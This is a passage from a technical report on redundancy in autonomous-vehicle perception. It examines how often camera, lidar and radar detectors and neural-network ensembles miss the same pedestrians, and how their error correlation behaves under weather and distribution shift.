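With a pedestrian in the road, only the first pair stops the car, so it should have the lower loss, and it does. Under the blend of individual and combined losses, it had the higher loss in this case. On an empty road, the first pair raises a false alarm and has the higher loss.

However, this loss would not keep both detectors accurate. If A gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.99 and B gives her 0.5, the loss pushes B upward only about a two-hundredth as strongly as B's own cross-entropy would. B might then never learn to recognise the people whom A recognises easily, so both would miss them if low sun blinded A's camera. Each of the decoders trained by Krieg and colleagues likewise became worse alone as the group improved. The loss would therefore also have to include each detector's own error, weighted heavily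 enough that each could still do the job by itself.

None of these studies trained pedestrian detectors with a diversity-promoting loss, so its benefit for that task is unknown. Such a loss can correct only the mistakes that appear in training, and a detector that has nearly memorised its training images shows few of the mistakes it will make on the road. Keeping some labelled images out of training would at least let the developer check whether the loss had reduced coincident misses on new images.

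The developer could use the same images to choose lambda, but the best value depends on the decision rule. In the experiment with five networks, a system that needed only one correct network did best at a lambda of 10. A majority vote did no better at any lambda than with separately trained networks. Rho was lowest at a lambda of 100, and choosing that value would have made the majority wrong on 36% of images instead of 8%.

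## Do camera, lidar and radar channels miss different objects?

If low sun blinds a camera, every network that uses its images may miss the same pedestrian, even if the networks were trained on different data or with different loss functions. A channel with another kind of sensor may still detect the pedestrian.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records visible light in colour and fine detail, which help a network tell a person from a post. It does not measure distance directly, so the network has to estimate it.

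Lidar sends out laser light and usually measures how long the reflections take to return. Each reflection gives the position of one point, and together the points trace an object's shape. Lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light. A small or distant object may return only a few points, and a very dark surface may return none.

Radar uses radio waves and also measures how fast an object is moving towards or away from the car. Darkness doesn't affect it and fog has little effect, but its picture is coarser. The radar on the research car that recorded the Boreas dataset has an angular resolution of 0.9 degrees, which is about 80 centimetres at 50 metres. The car's lidar has a horizontal resolution of 0.2 degrees, or about 17 centimetres at the same distance.

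Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed the faults and conditions that degrade each sensor. Most of these examples come from their review:

| Sensor | What can hide a person | What can create a false object |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Darkness, low sun, fog, dirt on the lens | Reflections, pictures of people |
| Lidar | Fog, snow, surfaces that absorb the laser, dirt on the window | Snowflakes, dust, light from other lidars |
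| Radar | Dirt or water on its cover, strong echoes from the surroundings | Echoes that bounce off walls, signals from other radars |

Many of these conditions affect one sensor but not another. However, dirt can cover any of the sensors, and a parked van can hide a child from all three. Some tasks also have only one suitable sensor. For example, lidar and radar cannot measure the colour of a traffic light, so adding them does not help when the camera channel misreads it.

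### Separate channels or one fused network

A car with three kinds of sensor may have fewer than three channels. Gottschalk and colleagues list several ways to connect sensors to networks. One is to give each sensor its own network and then combine the networks' detections. Another, called early fusion, is to feed the data from all the sensors into one network, which produces a single list of objects.

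In the Intel paper *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) points out that early fusion provides redundancy without independence. If mud covers the camera, the fused network loses an input that it relied on in training. It may then miss a pedestrian who is clear in the lidar data, and the system has no other channel to detect her.

Separate channels also let the system compare their outputs. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes a simulated car with separate obstacle detectors for lidar, camera and radar. A monitor compares the detectors' outputs in pairs to identify which detector has missed an object, misplaced it or misclassified it.

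A channel that uses only one sensor has less information than a network that fuses several. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on nuScenes, a collection of recorded street scenes. The mean average precision was 0.55 for a camera detector, 0.655 for a lidar detector and between 0.673 and 0.721 for four networks that fuse both sensors. A developer who keeps the channels separate gets two sets of detections to compare, but each is less accurate than a fused network's.

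A fused network can still serve as one channel alongside a camera-only or lidar-only network, but the two channels then share a sensor, and a fault in that sensor can affect both.

### The case for near-independence

The best-known argument for separate sensor channels comes from Mobileye, which develops driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a target of one accident caused by a sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Checking this target directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, which the paper compares to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

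One proposed design has three subsystems that use different technologies. Each subsystem classifies the current situation as dangerous or safe, and the car follows the majority. A safety-critical miss is a dangerous situation that the system classifies as safe, and a safety-critical ghost is a safe situation that it classifies as dangerous.

Their argument does not require complete independence. Two subsystems' misses are "one side c-approximate independent" if

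P(both miss) ≤ c × P(A misses) × P(B misses)

Shared misses are at most as common as they would be under independence when c is 1, and can be up to ten times as common when c is 10. The condition is one-sided because it sets no lower limit, so shared misses may also be rarer than under independence.

Suppose each subsystem has a probability of at most p of a miss and at most p of a ghost in an hour. The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three pairs, and each pair shares a miss with probability at most cp², so the majority's probability of a miss is at most 3cp². The same reasoning applies to ghosts, which gives

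P(miss or ghost) ≤ 6cp²

With c equal to 1, the system meets its target if p is about 1 in 77,000. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore conclude that about 100,000 examples can replace a billion if the developer tests each subsystem separately.

The requirement rises only slowly as c increases. The table below gives the requirement for each value of c, with the equivalent error correlation (rho) in the last column. The last two columns are not in the paper.

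| c | Each subsystem may miss once in | Highest rho that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77,000 hours | 0 |
| 10 | 245,000 hours | 0.00004 |
| 100 | 775,000 hours | 0.00013 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 million hours | 0.0013 |

When errors are this rare, c is roughly 1 + rho/p, so a small correlation produces a very large c. Even a c of 10,000, which seems like very weak independence, requires a rho as low as about 0.001.

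Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support their assumption with examples and do not measure c. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow disturb both cameras and lidar. But they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there, so the two would still rarely make the same type of mistake.

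The physics gives a stronger reason to expect different misses from camera and radar than from camera and lidar. As Possenti and colleagues explain, fog also weakens the laser signal, which shortens the lidar's range and reduces the number of points it returns. Fog can therefore make both camera and lidar miss objects, and it can also create ghosts in the lidar data.

### Mobileye's two subsystems

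Mobileye later described a design with two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Each builds a complete model of the surroundings. According to Mobileye's undated web page *True Redundancy*, the company built two development cars, one for each subsystem, that could drive on that subsystem alone. The company estimates that the design reduces the validation data needed from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands.

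In another undated description of its safety method, Mobileye says that the chance of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' separate chances. This formula assumes full independence and makes no allowance for c. Yet the same description says only that splitting the system by sensor "increases" independence, which is a much weaker and more plausible claim.

Weast wants sensing failures that could lead to a crash to occur at most once in 10 million hours. If a camera subsystem and a radar-lidar subsystem each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million hours. He estimates that 100 cars could test a subsystem to the 10,000-hour level within a few months.

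With a rho of 0.01, however, the pair would fail together about once in a million hours, which is ten times the target rate. Meeting the target would require a rho below about 0.0009. Gottschalk and colleagues showed that proving such a low correlation can take about as much driving as testing the whole system directly, so testing each subsystem for 10,000 hours leaves most of the safety case unproved.

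If the car brakes whenever either subsystem detects danger, it also brakes more often for objects that aren't there. Weast treats false alarms mainly as a comfort issue, assuming that following drivers keep a safe distance.

Separate subsystems have some advantages even when their failures are not independent. Amnon Shashua, a co-author of the 2017 paper, says on the *True Redundancy* page that if one subsystem fails, the other can keep driving the car safely, while a car with early fusion has to stop immediately. This benefit remains even if both subsystems often miss the same distant pedestrians, as long as the working one is good enough to drive alone.

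### What a camera and a lidar missed together

Cao and colleagues measured how often a camera detector and a lidar detector missed the same objects. They ran StreamPETR, which uses only the car's six cameras, and TransFusion-L, which uses only its lidar, on the nuScenes validation scenes. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they recorded whether both detectors, only one or neither found it. A detection counted if its box, seen from above, overlapped the real object's box enough.

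Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects. The camera detector alone found 8.6%, the lidar detector alone found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. The camera detector therefore missed 53.6% and the lidar detector 39.8%. The table gives the same calculation for each distance. The paper reports the shares found by both, one or neither detector, but not the independence figures or rho.

| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | Rho |
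|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

The misses were clearly not independent, even within 10 metres. Adding the camera to the lidar still reduced the share of missed objects at that range from 15.6% to 5.2%. Beyond 50 metres, it reduced the share only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

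The improvement at close range may come too late to help a moving car. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs roughly 25 metres to stop, so it has to detect a pedestrian in the 10–30 metre band or earlier. The second sensor reduced misses in that band by about a third.

Distance is an example of shared difficulty, since a faraway object covers fewer camera pixels and returns fewer lidar points. If distance were the only reason both sensors miss the same objects, their misses would be independent among objects at the same distance, and rho would be close to zero in every distance band.

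The table's overall figures imply that about 8% of objects were within 10 metres, 42% at 10–30 metres, 29% at 30–50 metres and 21% farther away. If misses had been independent within each band, about 23.6% of all objects would have been missed by both detectors. That is 2.3 percentage points above the 21.3% expected under full independence, while the actual figure was 9.9 points above it. Differences between the distance bands therefore account for only about a quarter of the excess.

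The rest must come from differences within the bands, such as an object's size or how much of it is hidden. One simple explanation is that some objects are undetectable to both detectors and that the misses are otherwise independent. To fit the counts, about 3% of objects within 10 metres would have to be undetectable, compared with 55% beyond 50 metres. The counts alone cannot confirm this explanation, because the calculation gives a share of undetectable objects for any two detectors whose misses are positively correlated.

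The measure c cannot be large when both detectors miss most objects. Beyond 50 metres, it could not have exceeded 1.3 even if the camera had missed everything that the lidar missed. Its fall from 1.78 within 10 metres to 1.22 beyond 50 metres therefore does not show that the detectors become more independent with distance, and rho suggests the opposite. For the same reason, the overall c of 1.46 does little to support the assumption by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. If each detector failed only once in 100,000 cases, a rho of 0.40 would correspond to a c of about 40,000.

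### Which objects the sensors catch for each other

The overlap also depends on the type of object:

| Object | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 50.6% | 29.3% | 26.4% | 0.51 |
| Car | 42.6% | 28.3% | 23.0% | 0.49 |
| Traffic cone | 53.0% | 55.5% | 38.7% | 0.37 |
| Pedestrian | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 0.31 |
| Bicycle | 64.5% | 60.2% | 46.0% | 0.31 |

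These miss rates and correlations are again calculated from the shares in the paper. The correlation (rho) was lower for pedestrians than for cars, but the two detectors missed pedestrians together more often because each was worse at finding them.

The camera helped most with small objects. It alone found 16.8% of traffic cones and 13.7% of pedestrians, but only 2.9% of trucks. Cao and colleagues explain that a truck is large enough to return laser points at long range, while a cone may return very few. The camera alone found 54% to 67% of the cones and pedestrians that had fewer than five lidar points, depending on the rule they used.

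The share of objects that only the camera found was highest at 10–30 metres. At that distance the lidar points were already sparse, but small objects still covered enough pixels for the camera detector. Lidar is therefore not the better sensor for every nearby object, contrary to a common assumption.

The gap between the camera and lidar detectors also varied with direction. The camera detector found 7 percentage points fewer objects than the lidar detector in front of the car and 20 points fewer behind it. The gap was probably larger behind the car because the rear camera has a wider lens. A developer who tested only the view ahead would therefore overestimate how well the camera could replace the lidar behind the car.

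### How much of the overlap comes from the sensors

Cao and colleagues also replaced the camera detector with two weaker ones in turn, keeping the same lidar detector. The share of pedestrians that only the camera detector found was 6.4% with FCOS3D, 9.5% with BEVFormer and 13.7% with StreamPETR. Since the lidar detector missed 50.8% of pedestrians in every case, the share that both detectors missed fell from 44.4% to 41.3% and then 37.1%. Some of the pedestrians that both detectors missed were therefore visible to the camera, but the weaker network had failed to detect them.

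This makes it hard to treat 0.40 as the correlation between cameras and lidar in general. The two detectors also differ in architecture, and the study does not report how often two camera detectors or two lidar detectors missed the same objects, so it is unclear how much of the difference in misses came from the sensors. A developer could test this by running all the detectors on the same objects and checking whether pairs that share a sensor miss the same ones more often than pairs that do not.

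The detectors also share a training dataset, nuScenes, so a gap in its scenes or a mistake in its labelling rules could cause misses in both. Training them on separate data might lower rho, but the experiments with image classifiers suggest it could also make each detector less accurate.

Some of the missed objects were barely visible. Both detectors missed about 91% of objects that were more than 50 metres away and had fewer than five lidar points. Few of those objects would have required the car to brake at that moment. Mobileye counts only perception errors that inevitably lead to a crash, so its error rates cover much rarer events than a missed object in a single frame. A car may also miss a pedestrian in one frame and detect her in the next. The correlation between dangerous failures could be lower than 0.40 if most shared misses are unimportant, or higher if the few dangerous ones have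 a common cause.

Cao and colleagues counted only misses, so their results do not show whether the camera and lidar detectors reported the same false objects. They also had no radar detector. Radar could detect some objects that cameras and lidar both miss, especially in fog, but these counts cannot show how many.

The main pattern also appeared in the KITTI and Waymo datasets, which come from cars with different sensors. The camera alone found 11.2% of pedestrians but only 3.8% of cars in KITTI, and 14.8% of pedestrians but only 5.1% of cars in Waymo. The analysis by distance covers only nuScenes.

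### Five views of the same digit

Gottschalk and colleagues ran a simpler test of different inputs using 3D-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned into three-dimensional point clouds, with 10,000 training and 2,000 test examples. They rotated the digits by five fixed angles and flattened each rotated version into an ordinary image. Each of five networks received every digit from only one of these angles.

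This table compares these networks with the five that all read the same images of letters:

| | Same image (letters) | Different views (digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one network | 91% | 75% |
| At least one of five right | 96% | 97% |
| At least three of five right | 92% | 82% |
| All five right | 85% | 39% |
| Average rho | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The share of inputs that all five networks got wrong was about an eighth of one network's average error rate when they were given different views, and a little under half when they were given the same image. A system that needs only one correct network therefore gained much more from the different views. Adding up the five networks' probabilities also raised accuracy to 89%, compared with 82% for the best single network.

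The improvement came with much worse individual networks. Digits are normally easier to classify than letters, but they are hard to recognise from some angles. A network with an awkward view makes many errors that the others do not share, which lowers rho without making any network better. The experiment does not show whether five networks with different views would outperform five that all had the best view.

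Even here, all five networks were wrong together about 30 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. With an average error rate of 25%, independent networks would all fail on about 0.1% of digits. These networks all failed on about 3%, perhaps because an ambiguous digit can remain ambiguous from every angle.

Penalising the networks for repeating each other's mistakes brought no further gain. When the researchers trained the networks together without this penalty, the average rho was 0.25 and at least one network was right on 97% of digits. A diversity weight of 10 lowered rho to 0.22 but also lowered that share to 96%. A weight of 100 lowered rho to 0.15 and the share to 88%. The different views had apparently already removed most of the overlap that the penalty could reduce.

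The five views are more like cameras in different positions than like a camera, a lidar and a radar. They all came from the same point cloud, so any distortion in it affected every network. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results do not carry over directly to physically different sensors, which might have less in common than the views do.

### Faults that affect several sensors

Using sensors that rely on different physics offers little protection against faults in the equipment and software they share. Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults into five groups: hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. They consider it reasonable to expect sensors to fail independently under some environmental conditions, such as sun that blinds a camera but not a radar. They warn that this expectation can be wrong for calibration faults, software faults and combinations.

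Calibration records each sensor's position and the direction it points. If vibration turns a sensor by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres to one side, which may be enough to make a pedestrian in the road appear to be on the pavement. The sensor still seems to work normally. If the camera and lidar are on the same bracket, one knock can shift both in the same direction, and their agreement would then make the wrong position look more trustworthy.

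Timing faults have a similar effect. Possenti and colleagues built a toolkit that adds artificial faults to recorded sensor data, including delays of up to 0.8 seconds for cameras and lidar and up to 2 seconds for radar. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 11 metres in 0.8 seconds. If only one channel is late, the two will report different positions for the pedestrian, but if both use the same faulty clock, they may report the same outdated position.

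Software can also stop sending data, lose part of it or deliver it in the wrong order. The taxonomy lists these faults for all three kinds of sensor, but they can affect one sensor alone. For example, a camera's driver can crash while the lidar keeps working. A fault becomes a common cause of failure when the channels share the part that fails, such as a clock, a power supply, a network switch or a software library.

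The camera and radar-lidar channels can also fail together if they share information that does not come from the sensors. For example, if both use the same map to decide which lane an object is in, an outdated map can cause both to place the object in the wrong lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a detailed map to convert positions in the camera image into positions on the road. Giving the radar-lidar channel a way to locate objects without that map would prevent an error in the map from affecting both channels.

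Some combinations of faults are harder to detect than either fault alone. A small crack in a lens may let in moisture that distorts the image only when it condenses. Fog can hide a lidar's alignment error by making the point cloud sparse and irregular. A monitor designed to detect one fault at a time may misclassify such a combination as an ordinary difficult scene.

Possenti and colleagues do not estimate how often these faults occur, so their review cannot show how much the faults add to the coincident error rate. Ordinary test recordings may contain very few of them, because developers normally collect data with working, calibrated sensors. Rho could therefore be low on such recordings because the most important common causes are missing from them.

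A developer could use the toolkit to look for failures that the camera and lidar channels share. The toolkit processes each sensor's data separately, but the developer can choose when faults occur, for example to delay the camera and lidar data together by the same amount. Running both channels on the altered recordings would show which pedestrians both now miss. The toolkit's severity levels are not calibrated against real faulty sensors, so the results would help find weaknesses in the design but could not predict how often those weaknesses would cause an accident.

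## Does diversity between channels survive a change in the inputs?

Suppose a developer trains two pedestrian detectors on images of dry streets, and the car then drives into its first snowfall. The snow can change how often the detectors disagree, how strongly their errors are correlated and how often both are wrong. These need separate measurements, because the detectors can look more diverse while protecting the car less. In this invented example, every image either contains a pedestrian or doesn't:

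| | Dry streets | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Each detector wrong | 5% | 30% |
| Detectors disagree | 5% | 30% |
| Error correlation (rho) | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Both wrong | 2.5% | 15% |

In the snow, the detectors disagree six times as often and rho falls. But they are also both wrong at the same time six times as often, because the rise in each detector's error rate outweighs the fall in rho.

More disagreement could at least warn the car that conditions are unfamiliar. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, tested this on CIFAR-10 images with 18 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and fog. Given one damaged and one ordinary image, disagreement between classifiers identified the damaged one 58% of the time when the damage was mildest and 79% when it was most severe, compared with 50% for guessing. A single classifier's confidence did slightly better, at 60% and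 83%, so this warning doesn't require a second channel.

### Why disagreement often equals the error rate

Two networks that are each wrong on 5% of inputs could disagree on anywhere from 0% of inputs, if they always give the same answer, to 10%, if they are never wrong together. Jiang and colleagues found that real pairs usually disagree about as often as one network is wrong. In one test, they trained networks on separate sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The networks were wrong on an average of 33.6% of test images, and pairs disagreed on 34.8%.

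Their explanation depends on calibration, which means that stated probabilities match real frequencies. A group of hundreds of detectors trained by the same method is calibrated if, among the images where 80% of the detectors report a pedestrian, 80% contain one, and likewise for every other share.

For those images, two randomly chosen detectors disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. A fifth of the detectors are wrong on the 80% of images with a pedestrian, and four fifths are wrong on the 20% without one, so the error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. The same calculation works for any share, so the disagreement and error rates are equal over all images.

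The error rate and the disagreement rate need not be equal on any single image. If every detector misses a certain pedestrian, that image adds to the error rate but not to the disagreement rate. For the two averages to be equal, other images must add more disagreement than error. An image on which one detector in ten is wrong does this, because the error rate is 10% but two detectors disagree 18% of the time.

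### The smallest possible overlap

The equality has a discouraging consequence for redundancy. Let each network have error rate e, let the two disagree on a share d of inputs, and let both be wrong on a share b. Network A alone is then wrong on e − b of the inputs, and so is network B. Whenever exactly one network is wrong, their answers differ, so d is at least 2(e − b). Rearranging gives

coincident error rate ≥ e − d/2

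With only two possible answers, this minimum is the exact rate of disagreement. With more, the networks can also disagree by giving different wrong answers, and the true rate is then higher than the minimum.

If the rate d at which two networks disagree equals the error rate e of each, the networks share at least half of their errors. For example, two networks that are each wrong on 5% of inputs and disagree on 5% are both wrong on at least 2.5%, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. Adding the second network can therefore at most halve the errors, however accurate the networks become.

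The equality is only approximate, though. The gap in the CIFAR-10 test is about one percentage point, which is small beside an error rate of 34% but would be ten times an error rate of 0.1%. The results therefore can't be applied directly to very reliable detectors.

It also fails for some ordinary test sets. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) trained 50 ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seeds. On ImageNet they were wrong on 24.1% of images and disagreed on 16.0%, so both models in an average pair were wrong on at least 16.1%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested a pair of ResNet-50s that were both wrong on 19.4%. The minimum is too low because, with 1,000 classes, some disagreements are between two wrong answers.

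### Agreement-on-the-line

The formula for the minimum applies in snow as well as on dry streets, but the error rate e and the disagreement rate d may no longer be equal in snow. Jiang and colleagues ran a first test of this on PACS, a collection of photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement stayed close to the error rate except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

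Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, then compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifted datasets. They plotted each network's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, using a probit scale, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. On many datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. The researchers also plotted the agreement between pairs of networks, meaning the share of inputs on which both gave the same answer. Where the accuracies lay on a line, the agreements lay on nearly the same one:

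probit(shifted accuracy) = slope × probit(familiar accuracy) + intercept

probit(shifted agreement) = slope × probit(familiar agreement) + intercept

If a pair's agreement equals its accuracy on familiar data, both formulas take the same input and give the same result, so disagreement and error rise together. The next table applies the published lines to an imaginary pair of networks with 5% error and 5% disagreement on familiar data. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of new photographs collected in the same way as CIFAR-10.

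| Test images | Each wrong | Disagree | Both wrong, at least | Both wrong, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.1% | 11.4% | 6.4% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 12.6% | 11.7% | 6.8% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 16.7% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 2.8% |

The two channels in this pair cannot have been wrong together on more than 5% of the original images, so their shared errors became more common in all three cases.

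Pairs with different architectures also follow the line, although their agreement does not equal their accuracy. For example, a more diverse pair with the same 5% error rates might disagree on 8% of the original images. Its minimum coincident error rate would be 1%, 2.5 times lower than the first pair's. In artificial snow, the line gives 20.9% disagreement and a minimum of 6.3%, only 1.4 times lower than the first pair's. These are minimums, not measured overlaps, but they suggest that a diverse pair can lose much of its advantage when the inputs change.

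Baek and colleagues used the line to estimate accuracy on shifted data from unlabelled images. On the datasets where the line fitted well, their better method was off by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on average. Treating agreement as accuracy was off by 2.6 to 9.0 points.

A developer could put the estimated error rate and the measured disagreement into the formula to get a minimum coincident error rate for a new town, without labelling any of its images. The result would be informative for networks that are wrong on a tenth of their inputs, but an estimate that is off by a percentage point is useless for detectors that each miss 1% of pedestrians.

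### Where the relation breaks down

Two of the eight datasets that Baek and colleagues examined most closely did not follow the line. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue that may be cancerous, with test images from a different hospital. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with test images from new locations. R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement on Camelyon17, and 0.74 and 0.42 on iWildCam. It was above 0.97 on the other six datasets.

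Both failures involve moving to a new place, which is also a common change for a car. The developer would at least have some warning, because when the accuracies stop following a line, the agreements do too, and the developer can check the agreements without labels.

There is little theory to predict when this will happen. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) studied a simple two-layer network that predicts numbers and whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. They measured disagreement as the squared difference between two networks' outputs. Whether disagreement followed a line depended on the size of the network and on whether the two networks shared training data or random weights. When it did, the line had the same slope as the line for error but could have a different intercept. Penalising large weights, a common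 type of regularization, made the relation only approximate.

A difference in intercept between the two lines matters for redundancy because, for numerical outputs, a shift can then change the average product of two networks' errors even when the slopes match. This product equals the networks' average squared error minus half their average squared disagreement, which is another form of the formula for the minimum. Networks whose error and disagreement rates were equal on familiar inputs may have unequal rates on the shifted ones.

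Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, raised the more practical objection that the proof by Jiang and colleagues requires calibration on the new inputs, which can't be checked without labels. A developer who has the labels can measure the error rate directly. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) had already found that calibration on familiar inputs does not guarantee calibration after a shift.

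Kirsch and Gal tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened as the networks disagreed more, even on ordinary test images, and was worse overall on CINIC-10, which adds downsized ImageNet photographs of the same classes. But the gap between error and disagreement levelled off. The equality of error and disagreement therefore seems more robust than the calibration meant to explain it, and Kirsch and Gal conclude that the calibration measures do not account for the equality.

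Redundancy does not necessarily become more effective if two networks' disagreement rate stops matching their error rate on unfamiliar inputs. If each network is wrong more often than the two disagree, they share more than half of their errors. They can share less than half only if they disagree more often than each is wrong.

Schirmer and colleagues also found that the lines for accuracy and disagreement broke down as calibration worsened, across 18 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. Only 10 of the 90 damaged versions of CIFAR-10 gave a close fit on all four measures of disagreement they compared. Fog gave a close fit on all four only at its mildest level. A method that works in light fog may therefore fail in thick fog, where the developer needs it most.

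Channels that start from the same pretrained network may differ too little. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested several ways of varying such networks during fine-tuning. Only starting each with a different random final layer reliably put agreement on the same line as accuracy. Networks pretrained on different datasets could also show this relation.

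### Overlap on unfamiliar photographs

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how often two channels fail on the same inputs. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, give the limits for one network's answers before and after a change to the images, and the same arithmetic applies to two channels. The share of inputs that both get wrong can be no larger than the smaller error rate, and no smaller than the sum of the error rates minus 1. If each is wrong on 39% of images, both may be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 39%. If each is wrong on 80%, both must be wrong on at least 60%, however different the channels are.

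The 2020 study of random seeds contains examples of both. Its ResNet-50s were wrong on an average of 39% of artificially brightened images and 80% of heavily pixelated ones. It also tested them on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. A second group of networks, called BiT, started from the same pretrained network and differed only in their final training. The study reports error and disagreement, from which the last column follows:

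| Networks | Test images | Error rate | Disagreement | Both wrong, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% | 48.7% |
| BiT | ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% | 10.6% |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% | 35.4% |

Disagreement roughly tripled for the ResNet-50s and quadrupled for BiT. Since two networks can't both be wrong more often than either one is, coincident errors at least doubled for the ResNet-50s, from at most 24.1% to at least 48.7%, and rose by a factor of at least 2.5 for BiT.

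Some of this increase comes from the choice of objects, because ObjectNet covers only 113 of ImageNet's classes. On ImageNet photographs of those classes, the ResNet-50s already disagreed 24.5% of the time. The figures also aren't enough to tell whether the ResNet-50s' errors stayed correlated on ObjectNet, because independent networks with such high error rates would both be wrong on 55% of its images. If the BiT networks' errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 23% of images, so their rho on ObjectNet was at least 0.49.

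The random seed also affected accuracy more on unfamiliar images. The ResNet-50s' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ImageNet, but 2.4 points on the pixelated images. Two channels that perform equally well in ordinary tests may therefore differ noticeably after a shift, and those tests would not show which is better.

Mania and Sra compared the right-or-wrong patterns of 66 classifiers on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way. For every group of three classifiers, they measured how often each pattern occurred, such as two right and one wrong. No pattern was more than about 38% more common on ImageNetV2, apart from a small fixed allowance. But they left out the cases where all three were right or all three were wrong, because their argument didn't depend on them.

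Their limits still allow a rough calculation for pairs of classifiers. On ImageNet, exactly one of the two was wrong on an average of 15% of images. With the fixed allowance, that share could rise to at most about 24% on ImageNetV2, an increase of 9 points. Each classifier's error rate rose by at least 11 points. A pair's coincident error rate is its average error rate minus half the share of images that exactly one gets wrong, so for an average pair it must have risen by at least 6.5 points. This happened even though the change was mild, from one set of ordinary photographs to another.

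*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) used kappa to measure how similar networks' errors were on altered pictures such as silhouettes, but did not report the coincident error rate. Two copies of one architecture trained on very different images generally made less similar errors than two architectures trained on the same images, although the difference was small for silhouettes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found this advantage of different training data over different architectures on ordinary photographs, and these results show it on altered ones too.

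*Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) reports that a diversity-promoting loss raised the accuracy of deep ensembles on corrupted images by 3.6%. Abe and colleagues found that their diversity losses affected ensembles on CIFAR-10.1 in much the same way as on CIFAR-10. Both results concern only the ensemble's combined answer, so they also do not show whether diversity between channels survives a change in the inputs.

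Physical tests can be expensive, so it helps to know which images to try first. Wei and colleagues used photographs that had been shown on a screen or printed and then photographed again under varied conditions. They damaged the original images in 18 artificial ways and, for each of 44 classifiers, ranked the images by the average probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. Under mild conditions, the fifth of the images with the lowest averages contained 67% of the failures on screen and 45% of those in print, compared with the 20% expected from a random fifth. They did not compare failures between classifiers. A developer with two channels could rank the images for each channel and begin with those that are risky for both.

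### When weather affects one sensor or both

When channels use different sensors, the effect of a shift in the inputs depends on which sensors it affects. In the nuScenes street scenes that Cao and colleagues examined, the lidar detector missed 39.8% of objects, including 31.2% that the camera detector also missed. If darkness made the camera detector useless but left the lidar detector unaffected, the share that both missed would rise to 39.8%. Disagreement would nearly double, with exactly one detector finding 60.2% of objects instead of 31.0%, even though the camera contributed nothing. Coincident misses could not rise above 39.8%, because the lidar detector would still find the other objects. In thick fog they could, because fog can make both detectors miss more.

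Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiCorrupt*, added such conditions to nuScenes recordings artificially. They tested five detectors that fuse camera and lidar data, at three levels of severity. The table gives the range across the detectors of the average share of the normal detection score that each kept:

| Condition | Sensor affected | Score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Camera | 93–99% |
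| Missing camera images | Camera | 84–99% |
| Fewer laser beams | Lidar | 63–79% |
| Fog | Both | 58–81% |
| Snow | Both | 75–83% |

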